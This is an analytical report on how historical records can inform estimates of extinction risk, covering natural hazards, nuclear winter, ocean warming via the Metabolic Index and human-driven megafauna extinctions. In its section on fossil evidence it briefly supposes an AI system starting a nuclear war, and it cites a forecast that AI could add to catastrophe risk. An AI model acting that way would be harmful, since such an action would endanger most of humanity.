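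Both factors are minimums because the limits cover all natural hazards combined. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008. If disease also made up 3.7% of the natural risk to humans, which is only a rough guess, the lower factor would rise from 14 to about 380.

Factors that large are possible in principle. Suppose a disease kills everyone it infects and has a 10% chance of reaching each of three isolated populations. The chance that it reaches all three is 0.1%. If travellers would carry it from any population to the other two, the chance rises to 27%, or about 270 times as high.

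But this example assumes a disease that kills everyone, and travel doesn't make a disease that deadly. The influenza of 1918 spread around the world and killed between 1% and 5% of people. Isolation can also be dangerous, since it leaves people without immunity. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

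It is easier to see how modern conditions could turn a natural event into a catastrophe short of extinction. Baum (2023) concludes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that deep human history provides little insight into the current risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards. Space weather is one of the hazards Baum thinks could be large. Solar storms didn't trouble early humans, who had no power grids, but a severe one could now black out a very wide area. Scientists can estimate from the past how often such storms happen, but not how much damage they would do today.

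Forecasters who estimate natural and new risks separately often get very different numbers for the two. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* quotes Ord's estimates of existential risk from pandemics over the next hundred years, which are 0.01% for natural pandemics and 3% for engineered ones. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones. The long survival record gives some support to the low natural estimates, but there is no such record for engineered pandemics, so those estimates are judgments. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites other researchers who consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, though they don't rule it out.

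### Kennedy's odds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-caused extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they call this judgment much more speculative than their limit on natural risk. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. US President John F. Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half.

They then suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. A 1 in 3 chance of war would mean a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year. That is more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk and more than 250 times the tightest one.

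The result depends heavily on the 0.1%:

| Share of nuclear wars that kill everyone | Chance of extinction in 1962 | Compared with 1 in 14,000 | Compared with 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 300 | 47 times as high | 2,900 times as high |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,000 | 4.7 times as high | 290 times as high |
| 0.01% | 1 in 30,000 | About half | 29 times as high |
| 0.001% | 1 in 300,000 | About a twentieth | 2.9 times as high |

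There are no past cases from which to estimate this share, because no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war. Scientists who model the effects disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would last. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, and another team's prediction of much milder effects. Even the higher death toll would leave around three billion people alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

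A forum post, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 1.8 billion, compared with 1 in 200,000 in its reading of Ord's assumptions. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% in an average year, Ord's figure implies that 0.05% of nuclear wars would kill everyone, close to the assumed 0.1%. The post's own figure implies a share about 18,000 times smaller than 0.1%. With that share, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been about 1 in 54 million, far below even the tightest natural limit.

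The year 1962 was also unusually dangerous. If all the nuclear risk since 1945 had come from that year's crisis, a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction spread over 81 years would average about 1 in 240,000 per year. This is below the 1 in 87,000 limit on natural risk, but about four times the rate of one in a million that fossil mammals suggest. So nuclear risk could exceed natural risk even if its average is below the limit, provided that the share of nuclear wars causing extinction isn't far below 0.1%.

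Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also mention a rough 1% estimate for the chance of 20 degrees of global warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable. That estimate looks less plausible now because, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the UN's climate panel has since narrowed its range for the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which it now puts at 2.5 to 4 degrees.

### Inventions that people might have feared

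Any one technology has a short record, so forecasters can count technologies instead of years. Freitas-Groff picked out the inventions in a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions that could plausibly have seemed to threaten something like extinction, and none of them caused it.

With no extinctions among n inventions, the observed frequency is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that the next one is certain to be safe. Freitas-Groff therefore started from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible extinction rate is before looking at the data. The prior was Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice for someone who wants to assume little. It has an average of 50%, and it works as if the forecaster had already seen half an extinction and half a safe invention. After n safe inventions, the estimate is

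0.5/(n + 1) = 1/(2 + 2n)

Freitas-Groff got three estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention, depending on how the inventions were counted:

- Counting each invention separately gives 0.6%, which implies about 81 inventions.
- Counting only distinct categories of invention gives 5%, which implies about nine.
- The highest estimate, 6.3%, implies about seven. For this one, Freitas-Groff worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly claim could cause extinction, and applied that share to past technologies.

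The choice of prior matters even more than the count:

| Prior | Average before any data | After 7 safe inventions | After 9 | After 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 1.3% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.1% | 0.012% |

Someone who initially thinks that about 1% of threatening inventions cause extinction will get an estimate 50 times lower than Freitas-Groff's, whichever count they use. The data contain no extinctions, so the half extinction in the formula comes entirely from the prior.

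A forecaster can avoid using a prior by asking only which extinction rates are too high to fit the history. Freitas-Groff calculated the rate that would have left a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions, which was 5.5% per invention with the largest count of inventions and 48.7% with the smallest. Like the limit from 81 years of nuclear weapons, these limits are too high to be much use.

The choice of which inventions to list is also subjective. People at the time might not have worried about a technology that seems frightening in hindsight, or might have feared one that now seems harmless. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a century ago the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. The choice matters because adding dozens of harmless inventions lowers the estimate without providing any new evidence about the dangerous ones.

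Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates from this prior should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because they ignore everything else we know, including how long humans have survived. But in a forum post about the work, Freitas-Groff gives personal estimates that are higher than the report's priors.

### Does a safe history of technology carry over?

Steinhardt argues that the mere presence of a new technology can't raise the risk of catastrophe far above the base rate. People have developed many technologies, and none has killed 1% of the world's people within a decade, Steinhardt's threshold for a catastrophe. The deadliest events were wars, famines and epidemics, while technological accidents killed far fewer people.

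This depends partly on how one assigns causes. Steinhardt counts deaths in the world wars as deaths from war, but those wars would probably have killed fewer people without industrial weapons. The argument works better for accidents with a technology than for its deliberate use.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* makes a similar argument about deliberate use. It fits a Pareto distribution to yearly deaths from conflict between 1400 and 2000. In this distribution, the chance that a year's death toll exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so a larger α makes extreme years rarer. Suppose that conflict kills at least 1% of the world's people in one year per century. The chance that it kills everyone in a given year is then 1 in 10,000 if α is 1, and 1 in 10 billion if α is 4.

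The post uses the 32 deadliest years to estimate an extinction risk of about 9 in a trillion per year. It argues that weapons also improved a great deal over those six centuries, so a much higher figure for modern weapons would need extraordinary evidence.

However, the estimate depends enormously on the choice of data. The post quotes another estimate, also from a Pareto distribution but fitted to different data on wars, that works out at about 0.012% per year, roughly 14 million times as high. In the post's data, wars killed only about 1% of the world's people in even the worst year, so any estimate for extinction has to extrapolate to a death toll a hundred times larger. Nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of the 601 years, and nobody used them in war after 1945.

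A safe record also becomes less relevant as a technology's capabilities change. There were only a few atomic bombs in 1945, while ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and a more recent total of about 12,500. The early part of the 81-year record therefore provides no evidence about a war between large arsenals. For AI, most of the four-year record covers systems less capable than today's, and none of it covers more capable ones.

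Taken to an extreme, this objection would make all history irrelevant, because every technology is new at first. Steam engines, aircraft and computers all gave people new capabilities without causing extinction. This is evidence that most new capabilities don't cause extinction, but it's much weaker evidence about a technology that differs from those in a way that could make it dangerous.

Steinhardt therefore looks for technologies that share properties with past causes of catastrophe. Epidemics and invasive species spread by copying themselves, and armies do damage by coordinating. Almost no technologies can do both, but Steinhardt thinks AI could. Counting past events gives a 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 10% of people in the next 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, which is a personal judgment.

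Calendar years may also be the wrong way to measure exposure. Steinhardt notes that the world economy doubled as many times after 1900 as between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes tended to occur once per fixed number of doublings, they should be far more frequent per decade now than in the distant past. Steinhardt doesn't see that pattern in the data so far. For example, there were nine major famines in the first half of the 20th century and only one in the second, and major wars also became less common.

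The safety of past technologies also depended partly on people's efforts to prevent disasters. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports their concern that these bacteria could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. If nobody makes them, they will be missing from any count of past inventions, as will other dangerous technologies that people chose not to build. The count will also include some technologies that might have been much deadlier without precautions.

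## Can past mass extinctions show how much damage a technology could do?

For some technologies, researchers can start from the physical effect that would do the damage, which a count of past inventions leaves out. Smoke blocks sunlight whether an asteroid or a nuclear war lit the fires, and carbon dioxide warms the sea whether it comes from a volcano or a power station. If a similar effect occurred in the distant past, fossils show how much of life died out.

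Past mass extinctions give a forecaster an estimate of how severe a similar shock would be. This method works fairly well for warming seas. It works less well for nuclear war, mainly because the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs probably caused much deeper darkness than today's arsenals could.

### Darkness after an impact and after a nuclear war

Payne and colleagues compare the aftermath of the end-Cretaceous asteroid impact to that of a global nuclear war. In both cases, particles high in the atmosphere block sunlight, the land cools and plants stop growing. Height matters because soot in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out within weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years, according to the National Academies' review *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

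Climate simulations at the severe end of the published range use very different amounts of soot for the two events:

| | Asteroid impact | War between the US and Russia | War between India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot in the stratosphere | 15 billion tonnes | 150 million tonnes | 5 to 47 million tonnes |
| Effect on plant growth | No photosynthesis for over a year | Crop calories down about 90% after three to four years | Crop calories down 7% to 50% |

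Photosynthesis fails when sunlight drops below about 1% of its normal level, according to *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. The National Academies estimate that a nuclear war could reduce usable light at sea by up to 50% in the worst case. If 150 million tonnes of soot halved the sunlight, and each further 150 million tonnes halved what was left, it would take about a billion tonnes to reach 1%, nearly seven times the soot estimated for the largest war. The amount needed would probably be higher, because dense soot clumps together and falls out faster.

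A nuclear war would therefore probably not stop photosynthesis worldwide. Crops would fail largely because of the cold, and the resulting famine could still kill most people. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes an estimate that a war between the US and Russia would kill over five billion people. That estimate used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so about 80% of people would die. The same share today would leave fewer than two billion people alive, not the three billion you get by subtracting five billion from the current population.

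Researchers also disagree about how severe a winter the asteroid caused. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* estimates from rocks at the crater and elsewhere that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, a fifth of earlier estimates. Sulphur compounds reflect sunlight, so the winter may have been milder. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, also argue that the cooling was milder and that soot was its main cause.

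If the impact winter was milder than older estimates suggest, a nuclear winter would be more dangerous than a comparison with those estimates implies. The estimate of how many species died comes from fossils and would stay the same, so a weaker shock would mean that life was more sensitive to it.

The asteroid's size alone doesn't determine how strong the shock was, either. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* attributes the stratospheric soot to burning rock at the impact site rather than wildfires. If that is right, an equally large asteroid landing elsewhere might have killed far fewer species.

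### Would the soot get high enough?

The main dispute about nuclear winter is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies' committee reviewed existing research, without doing its own modelling, and found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. Studies conflict on whether burning cities would send that much there. The amount depends on how much fuel modern cities contain, how much of it burns, how much becomes soot and how much of the soot is washed out by rain on the way up.

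The number of weapons also matters. Many early studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than exist today. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000, while the simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot has 4,400. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, the committee's war would produce about 70 million tonnes, though the amount also depends on the targets.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories generally don't. Ross attributes much of this disagreement to institutional interests. If the cooling from a successful first strike would also starve the attacker, the case for weapons designed for such a strike is weaker. These interests are a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but they don't show that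 the laboratories' soot estimates are wrong. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

Fossils can't resolve this dispute. An asteroid impact and a burning city send soot upwards in different ways, so the extinction is evidence only about what happens once the soot is high in the atmosphere.

### How the Metabolic Index works

Warming seas allow a closer comparison, because carbon dioxide has the same effect whatever its source. Warm water holds less oxygen, and animals living in it need more. The Metabolic Index combines the two effects by dividing the oxygen an animal can get by the oxygen it needs:

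Φ = A × Bⁿ × P / e^[−(E/k)(1/T − 1/T₀)]

1. **Supply.** P is the pressure of oxygen in the water. A measures how well the species copes with low oxygen at a reference temperature, T₀.
2. **Demand.** T is the water temperature in kelvin, and k is a physical constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. E sets how quickly the species' need for oxygen rises as the water warms. When T equals T₀, the bottom of the fraction is 1.
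3. **Body size.** B is body mass. Larger animals need more oxygen but can also take in more, and n shows which effect is stronger. If n were −0.1, for example, an animal a thousand times heavier would have half the index.
4. **Threshold.** At an index of 1, an animal gets just enough oxygen to survive at rest. To feed, breed and escape predators it needs about 1.5 to 7 times as much, depending on the species. Where the index is below that level, a population can't last.

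*Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction* (Penn, Deutsch and colleagues, 2018) used a version without the body-size term. For the average species in its data, 1/A is about 4.5 kilopascals and E is about 0.4 electronvolts. Suppose such a species needs an index of 3 and the reference temperature is 15°C. Surface water has an oxygen pressure of about 21 kilopascals.

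| Water | Index | Can the species persist? |
|---|---|---|
| 15°C, full oxygen | 4.7 | Yes |
| 15°C, 20% less oxygen | 3.7 | Yes |
| 25°C, full oxygen | 2.7 | No |
| 25°C, 20% less oxygen | 2.2 | No |

Ten degrees of warming makes the water uninhabitable for this species even with no loss of oxygen. If the water has less oxygen to begin with, less warming is enough.

### Fitting the model to the end-Permian extinction

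Volcanic eruptions at the end of the Permian raised carbon dioxide to up to ten times today's level, according to *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, and 80% to 90% of marine species died out. Penn and colleagues tested how much of the extinction the index could explain.

They first simulated the ocean before and after the eruptions. Tropical surface water warmed by about 11°C, the ocean lost 76% of its oxygen, and the share of the seafloor with almost no oxygen rose from 0.1% to about 40%. These results fit the chemical evidence in rocks of that age.

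Nobody can measure how much oxygen an extinct species used, so the researchers filled the simulated ocean with many imaginary species, made by combining the physiological traits of 61 living species, mostly crustaceans and fish. Each imaginary species occupied every part of the Permian ocean where its index was high enough. About 95% of the combinations had somewhere to live, which suggests that modern traits are a reasonable substitute for those of extinct species.

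When the simulated ocean warmed, a species with average traits lost more than 90% of its habitat. Penn and colleagues counted a species as extinct if its habitat loss exceeded a chosen threshold. The model predicted more extinctions near the poles than in the tropics, because tropical species already lived in warm, low-oxygen water and could move as those conditions spread, while polar species had no colder water to move to. Fossils show the same pattern, and the model accounts for more than half of the regional losses.

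In *Avoiding ocean mass extinction from climate warming*, Penn and Deutsch used the end-Permian extinction to estimate how much habitat a marine species can lose before it dies out, which nobody knows from direct observation. According to Pinsky and Fredston, in *A stark future for ocean life*, the threshold that best fits the fossils is a loss of 50% to 70%. A species that loses 60% of its habitat would therefore die out if the threshold is 50% but survive if it is 70%.

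### Marine losses by 2300

Penn and Deutsch applied the same model to the modern ocean. *Avoiding ocean mass extinction from climate warming* (2022) projects that, under high emissions, species losses from warming and lack of oxygen would match those from all direct human impacts within about a century. By 2300, the losses from warming and lack of oxygen would amount to a mass extinction comparable to those in the fossil record. Reversing the growth in emissions would cut the extinction risk by more than 70%.

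The high-emissions case assumes up to 5°C of warming by 2100 and more afterwards. In Stanford University's earlier *What caused Earth's biggest mass extinction?*, Penn estimated that upper-ocean warming on such a path would reach about 20% of the end-Permian level by 2100 and 35% to 50% by 2300. In the low-emissions case, which keeps warming below 2°C, climate change would threaten marine species less than fishing or habitat loss would. Pinsky and Fredston point out that the world is not on the worst-case path.

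Climate change affects 45% of the marine species at risk of extinction, but Princeton University's *Unchecked global emissions on track to initiate mass extinction of marine life* ranks it fifth among the current causes, after overfishing, transport, urban development and pollution.

The model's main weakness is that it leaves out secondary extinctions, which happen when a species loses others it depends on. Suppose warming directly kills 10% of predator species and 40% of prey species. A model based only on oxygen would predict that 10% of predator species die out. The total would be 24% if each predator could live on either of two prey species, and 46% if each depended on only one.

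The fitted threshold already includes some of these losses, because the fossil record doesn't show whether a species suffocated or starved. This makes the threshold lower than it would be for direct losses alone. The projection for 2300 therefore assumes that extinctions would spread through modern food webs about as readily as they did through Permian ones, which nobody has tested. Payne and colleagues describe separating direct from secondary extinctions as a remaining challenge. Researchers studying extinction on land have paid more attention to food webs but less to physiology.

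The same problem arises if something besides heat and lack of oxygen killed many Permian species. *Thermal and nutrient stress drove Permian–Triassic shallow marine extinctions* finds that temperature and changes in plankton growth best explain the losses near the equator. If the changes in plankton growth were worse than any we should expect now, a threshold fitted to the Permian would make the projection for 2300 too high.

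Pinsky and Fredston point out further gaps in the projection, which covers all marine life but uses traits from only a few dozen species. They add that some species may evolve greater tolerance or survive in small pockets of cooler water, and that nobody knows how quickly species can spread into newly suitable areas. The model is still the best example of this use of the fossil record, since it correctly predicted where extinctions were worst.

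### Does the same shock always do the same damage?

A shock may do more harm at some times than at others. *Why the Early Paleozoic was intrinsically prone to marine extinction* applies the Metabolic Index to oceans of more than 400 million years ago. When oxygen is already scarce, more species are close to their limits, so the same warming kills more of them.

In *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* (2026), Sudakow, Myers and colleagues looked for such differences over the past 539 million years. This is the study Bidlauskienė reported, which identified five long-lasting climate states. The team used oxygen isotopes as a record of temperature and carbon isotopes as a record of the carbon cycle, and looked for periods in which both kept returning to similar values. The boundaries between the five states fall at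 447, 358, 239 and 57 million years ago.

They then calculated a vulnerability index for marine animals:

V = ln[(p + q) / (D / average D)]

Here p is the rate at which new genera appear, q is the rate at which genera die out, and D is the number of genera alive. The index is high when genera appear and die out quickly and few are alive. Sudakow and colleagues report that the index was higher near the boundaries and that the five largest mass extinctions all coincided with peaks.

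Part of this result follows from the formula. If p is 0.2, q is 0.3 and diversity is average, V is −0.69. A mass extinction that doubles q and halves diversity raises V to 0.47. A peak in V during a mass extinction is therefore not evidence that life was fragile beforehand.

The dates of the boundaries are a better test, because they come from chemistry and not from counts of genera:

| Mass extinction | Million years ago | Nearest boundary | Timing of the extinction |
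|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 444 | 447 | 3 million years after |
| Late Devonian | 372 | 358 | 14 million years before |
| End-Permian | 252 | 239 | 13 million years before |
| End-Triassic | 201 | 239 | 38 million years after |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | 57 | 9 million years before |

Of the five mass extinctions, only the end-Ordovician is close to a boundary, although a smaller extinction at the end of the Devonian, 359 million years ago, is too. Three of the five came millions of years before the nearest boundary, so it is hard to see how crossing it could have made them worse. The index was also below zero before the latest boundary was reached. One of the study's reviewers warned in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that Earth's history contains so many events that some were bound to fall near the boundaries.

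Study co-author Andrej Spiridonov told Robitzski (2026, *'Critical Transition': Earth's Chemistry Wobbled During Its 5 Biggest Mass Extinctions*) that the study doesn't show that environmental turbulence causes mass extinctions. Spiridonov also said that the current era is exceptionally stable and that the same disturbance would have done more harm in other eras. If so, forecasts based on the end-Permian extinction may be too pessimistic about marine life today. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the index measures how quickly genera appeared and disappeared, not how they responded to a shock of known size.

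### Lost species and lost people

The share of species that go extinct in a disaster is a poor guide to the share of people who would die in one. A nuclear winter could starve most of humanity without wiping out many other species, because a species survives if a small population does. An engineered disease could in principle kill everyone and leave every other species unharmed.

A marine mass extinction might have the opposite result. Wild-caught sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat and 3.5% of the protein. Losing them would be a disaster for many coastal communities, but most people could still eat. The warming that killed the fish would be a greater danger to people than the loss of the fish, because of heat on land and damage to farming. The marine model doesn't cover these effects.

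The speeds of past and future shocks are also difficult to compare. *Habitability at the edge of the redox boundary* (Bagherpour, Ardakani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that equatorial seas in what is now Iran warmed from 25 to 35°C at the end of the Permian in no more than about 37,000 years. The warming may have been steady, or most of it may have happened within a few centuries. The same ten degrees could be far deadlier over a few centuries, because species would have much less time to move or adapt.

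*Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* has the same difficulty. It finds that temperatures probably changed by at least 5.2°C, and at more than 10°C per million years, in each of the five largest mass extinctions. But the study notes that these rates can't show the true pace over short periods. If geologists can measure temperature just once every million years, a rise of 5°C within a thousand years looks like 5°C per million years.

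The problem is worse for darkness, because a nuclear winter would last about a decade and even the best fossil timelines have steps of about a thousand years. *Climatic niche conservatism shapes the macroevolution, extinction, and survivorship of crocodile-line archosaurs* tracks habitats in steps of about five million years, so it needed separate climate simulations for the impact winter. Fossils show which species survived that winter, but estimates of its length and severity come mainly from the kind of models that researchers dispute when they are applied to nuclear war.

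### Severity and probability

Even a perfect measure of severity would be only part of a forecast. For nuclear war, the chance of human extinction through nuclear winter is

chance of war × chance that enough soot reaches the stratosphere × chance that such a winter kills everyone

Past extinctions provide some evidence about the last of these. Historians and political scientists are better placed to estimate the chance of war, and fire and climate scientists are better placed to estimate the chance that enough soot rises. In the calculation based on Kennedy's odds, the assumption that 0.1% of nuclear wars cause extinction covers both the chance that enough soot rises and the effects of that soot. Fossils are therefore relevant to part of that 0.1%, but not to the one-in-three chance of war.

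For fossil fuels, the chance of a severe shock depends on how much carbon people burn. Penn and Deutsch give separate results for high and low emissions, but their model can't predict how much people will emit.

The method also requires the technology to cause a physical change that has happened before. If an AI system started a nuclear war, the asteroid impact would be a rough guide to the effects of the smoke. A forecaster could not use the impact to estimate how likely an AI system is to start such a war, or what harm the system might do in other ways.

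## What happened to existing species when a more capable one arrived?

The best evidence of what happens when the danger is another species, rather than an asteroid or eruption, comes from the spread of humans around the world. As they spread, humans met large mammals that had never seen a person. On some continents most of these species died out, while on others nearly all survived.

Most of these losses, the Late Quaternary extinctions, took place between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, though they reached many islands later.

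### Losses by region and size

The table counts mammal species weighing more than 10 kg. Giants are those over a tonne.

| Region | Species before | Species lost | Share lost | Giants lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa and Arabia | 136 | 7 | 5% | 1 of 6 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 97 | 8 | 8% | 2 of 5 |
| Northern Eurasia and North Africa | 96 | 22 | 23% | 8 of 8 |
| South and Central America | 93 | 51 | 55% | 9 of 9 |
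| North America | 86 | 57 | 66% | 5 of 5 |
| Australasia | 56 | 38 | 68% | 4 of 4 |
| World | 493 | 168 | 34% | 26 of 33 |

The regions add up to more than the world total because some species lived in several of them.

A species' size affected its chance of extinction about as much as its location did. Worldwide, 11% of species between 10 and 50 kg died out, compared with 55% of those between 150 and 400 kg and 79% of those over a tonne. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer list of plant-eaters over a tonne and reports that 46 of 57 species died out, including giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Small animals and plants mostly survived.

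The 493 species leave out rodents, bats and other small animals, which make up most mammals, so the 34% is not the share of all mammals that died out. People sometimes quote it that way, as Steinhardt does in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) counted 351 extinctions among 6,065 mammal species of all sizes over the past 126,000 years, or about 6%.

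The mistake affects the comparison with background extinction. Losing 34% of species in 40,000 years is a rate of about 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), far above the 0.4 to 1.8 E/MSY that fossil species suggest for mammals in general. Losing 6% in 126,000 years is about 0.5 E/MSY, which is within that range. The true rate for all mammals is probably higher, since small species are easier to miss. Still, these extinctions are so unusual because they fell heavily on large animals in particular places.

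Even in North America, the losses were slow by human standards. An average large mammal species had about a 3.6% chance of dying out per century if the losses took 3,000 years, or about 1.1% if they took 10,000 years.

### Humans or climate?

Humans spread through the Americas as the last ice age was ending, so the changing climate could also have killed the large animals there. In a 2006 review, the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky concluded that humans set off the extinctions in many parts of the world, while climate influenced when and where they happened and perhaps how many species died. According to Steinhardt's summary, they blamed humans for almost all the losses in Australia and on most islands, and climate for most of the losses in Eurasia. They thought humans did most of the damage in North America and climate made it worse.

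In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) compared 229 countries and regions to test whether humans or climate explained the extinctions. For each one, they worked out the share of large mammals that had died out, how much the climate had changed since the coldest part of the last ice age, and how long the animals had lived alongside hominins. The share lost ranged from zero in 31 places to 78% in Uruguay. Losses were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved, and highest where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. Adding climate to a model based on hominin history improved its fit only slightly.

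Neighbouring countries in the sample of 229 share most of their animals and much of their history, so they are not independent data points. The team corrected for this statistically, but there are only a few continents, and many other things changed around the time humans reached each one.

Andermann and colleagues looked at timing instead:

1. They assumed that the extinction rate depended on one factor, such as human population or global temperature.
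2. They fitted that relationship to the estimated extinction dates of the 351 species.
3. They simulated the losses, starting from the 6,065 species alive 126,000 years ago.
4. They scored how closely the simulated losses matched the real ones.

| Factor in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Area of land that humans occupied | 97.1% |
| Human population | 96.0% |
| Human population and temperature together | 95.6% |
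| Global temperature | 63.6% |
| Speed of temperature change | 60.2% |
| None (constant extinction rate) | 59.4% |

The 96% doesn't mean that humans caused 96% of the extinctions. A model in which nothing changes over time scores 59%. Human population and the number of extinctions both grew steeply towards the present, so anything else that grew in the same way would score well too. And 80 of the 351 species died out after 1500, when hardly anyone doubts that humans were responsible. Those species raise the human model's score but are little evidence about the causes of earlier extinctions, such as the mammoths'.

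Regional dates are better evidence. Andermann and colleagues estimate that the extinction rate rose in Australia between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago and in North America between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago. Both periods overlap with the arrival of humans. On Madagascar the rate rose only within the last 5,000 years, and in Africa they found no clear rise. A global change in climate probably would not have produced such different dates.

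Later work by ecologists mostly agrees. Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning (2023), in *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion*, found that losses followed the spread of humans rather than changes in climate. Svenning and colleagues point out that extinctions were about as severe in forests as in grasslands and deserts, and that many of the lost species tolerated a wide range of climates. They also cite a genomic study of 139 surviving species of large mammals, which found that more than 90% had declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago.

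These studies are not fully independent. The ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning worked on three of them, and Søren Faurby worked on both Sandom's and Andermann's studies.

Researchers remain split over what caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. Stewart and colleagues reviewed 360 papers from 1959 to 2024 in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025). Overall, 23% of the papers named humans as the main cause, 23% named climate, and 20% named a mixture. In ecology journals, 36% named humans and 17% climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which covers the past 2.6 million years, 31% named climate and 15% humans. Most archaeology papers didn't name a main cause.

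Archaeologists and geologists have good reasons to be cautious about global models. About a third of Australia's extinct large species have no reliable dates. Some others may have died out before humans arrived, or survived alongside them for tens of thousands of years. Archaeologists have found few sites with clear evidence that people butchered an extinct species. Supporters of the hunting explanation reply that a small human population hunting a species for a fairly short time would leave few such sites. Stewart and colleagues found no agreement on how many to expect.

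There is much less doubt that humans caused extinctions on islands. New Zealand's moa, a group of giant flightless birds, seem to have had a stable population until people arrived in the 13th century. They died out within roughly two centuries, about 600 years ago. No ice age was ending at the time. Cases like this make it likely that humans also caused most of the losses in Australia and the Americas, even if climate affected which species died and when.

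### How a hunter can outlast its prey

Human hunters could live on other food, which Steinhardt sees as one reason they were so dangerous. The standard model of predators and prey, which dates from the 1920s, shows why that matters:

yearly change in prey = rN − aPN

N is the number of prey, r is their fastest yearly growth rate, P is the number of hunters, and a is the share of the remaining prey that one hunter kills in a year. The prey decline whenever there are more than r/a hunters.

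If a population of ground sloths can grow by 3% each year and each hunter kills 0.001% of the remaining sloths each year, the population declines when there are more than 3,000 hunters.

- If the hunters eat only sloths, their own numbers fall as sloths become scarce. Once there are fewer than 3,000 hunters, the sloths recover.
- If deer, fish and plants keep the number of hunters at 4,000, the sloths decline by 1% a year however rare they become. A million sloths would be down to the last one in about 1,400 years.

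In the second case, the hunters might hardly notice the decline. Sloth numbers would fall by about a quarter in 30 years, and by the time 10,000 sloths were left, each hunter would be killing only one every ten years.

A faster-breeding species, whose population could grow by 30% a year, would withstand 30,000 equally skilled hunters. Animals with no experience of humans were easier to kill because they didn't run away. If that let each hunter kill five times as many sloths, 600 hunters would be enough to start the decline.

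However, the model assumes that hunters keep killing the same share of a species as it becomes rare. In practice, they might stop looking for sloths and concentrate on deer, which would let a few sloths survive. Switching to deer would help the sloths less if hunters still killed every sloth they met.

A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of animals to infect, unless it can also live in another species or survive for long outside a host. For example, the chytrid fungus has driven amphibian species extinct, partly because it also infects other amphibians that tolerate it.

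Some animals probably died out even though people rarely hunted them. Sabre-toothed cats, dire wolves, several large scavenging birds and some dung beetles disappeared along with the big plant-eaters, many of them presumably because they had lost their food.

### Why did Africa lose so little?

African animals also bred slowly, yet most of them survived. The usual explanation is that they evolved alongside hominins for millions of years and became wary of them as hominins got better at hunting. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such preparation when skilled hunters arrived.

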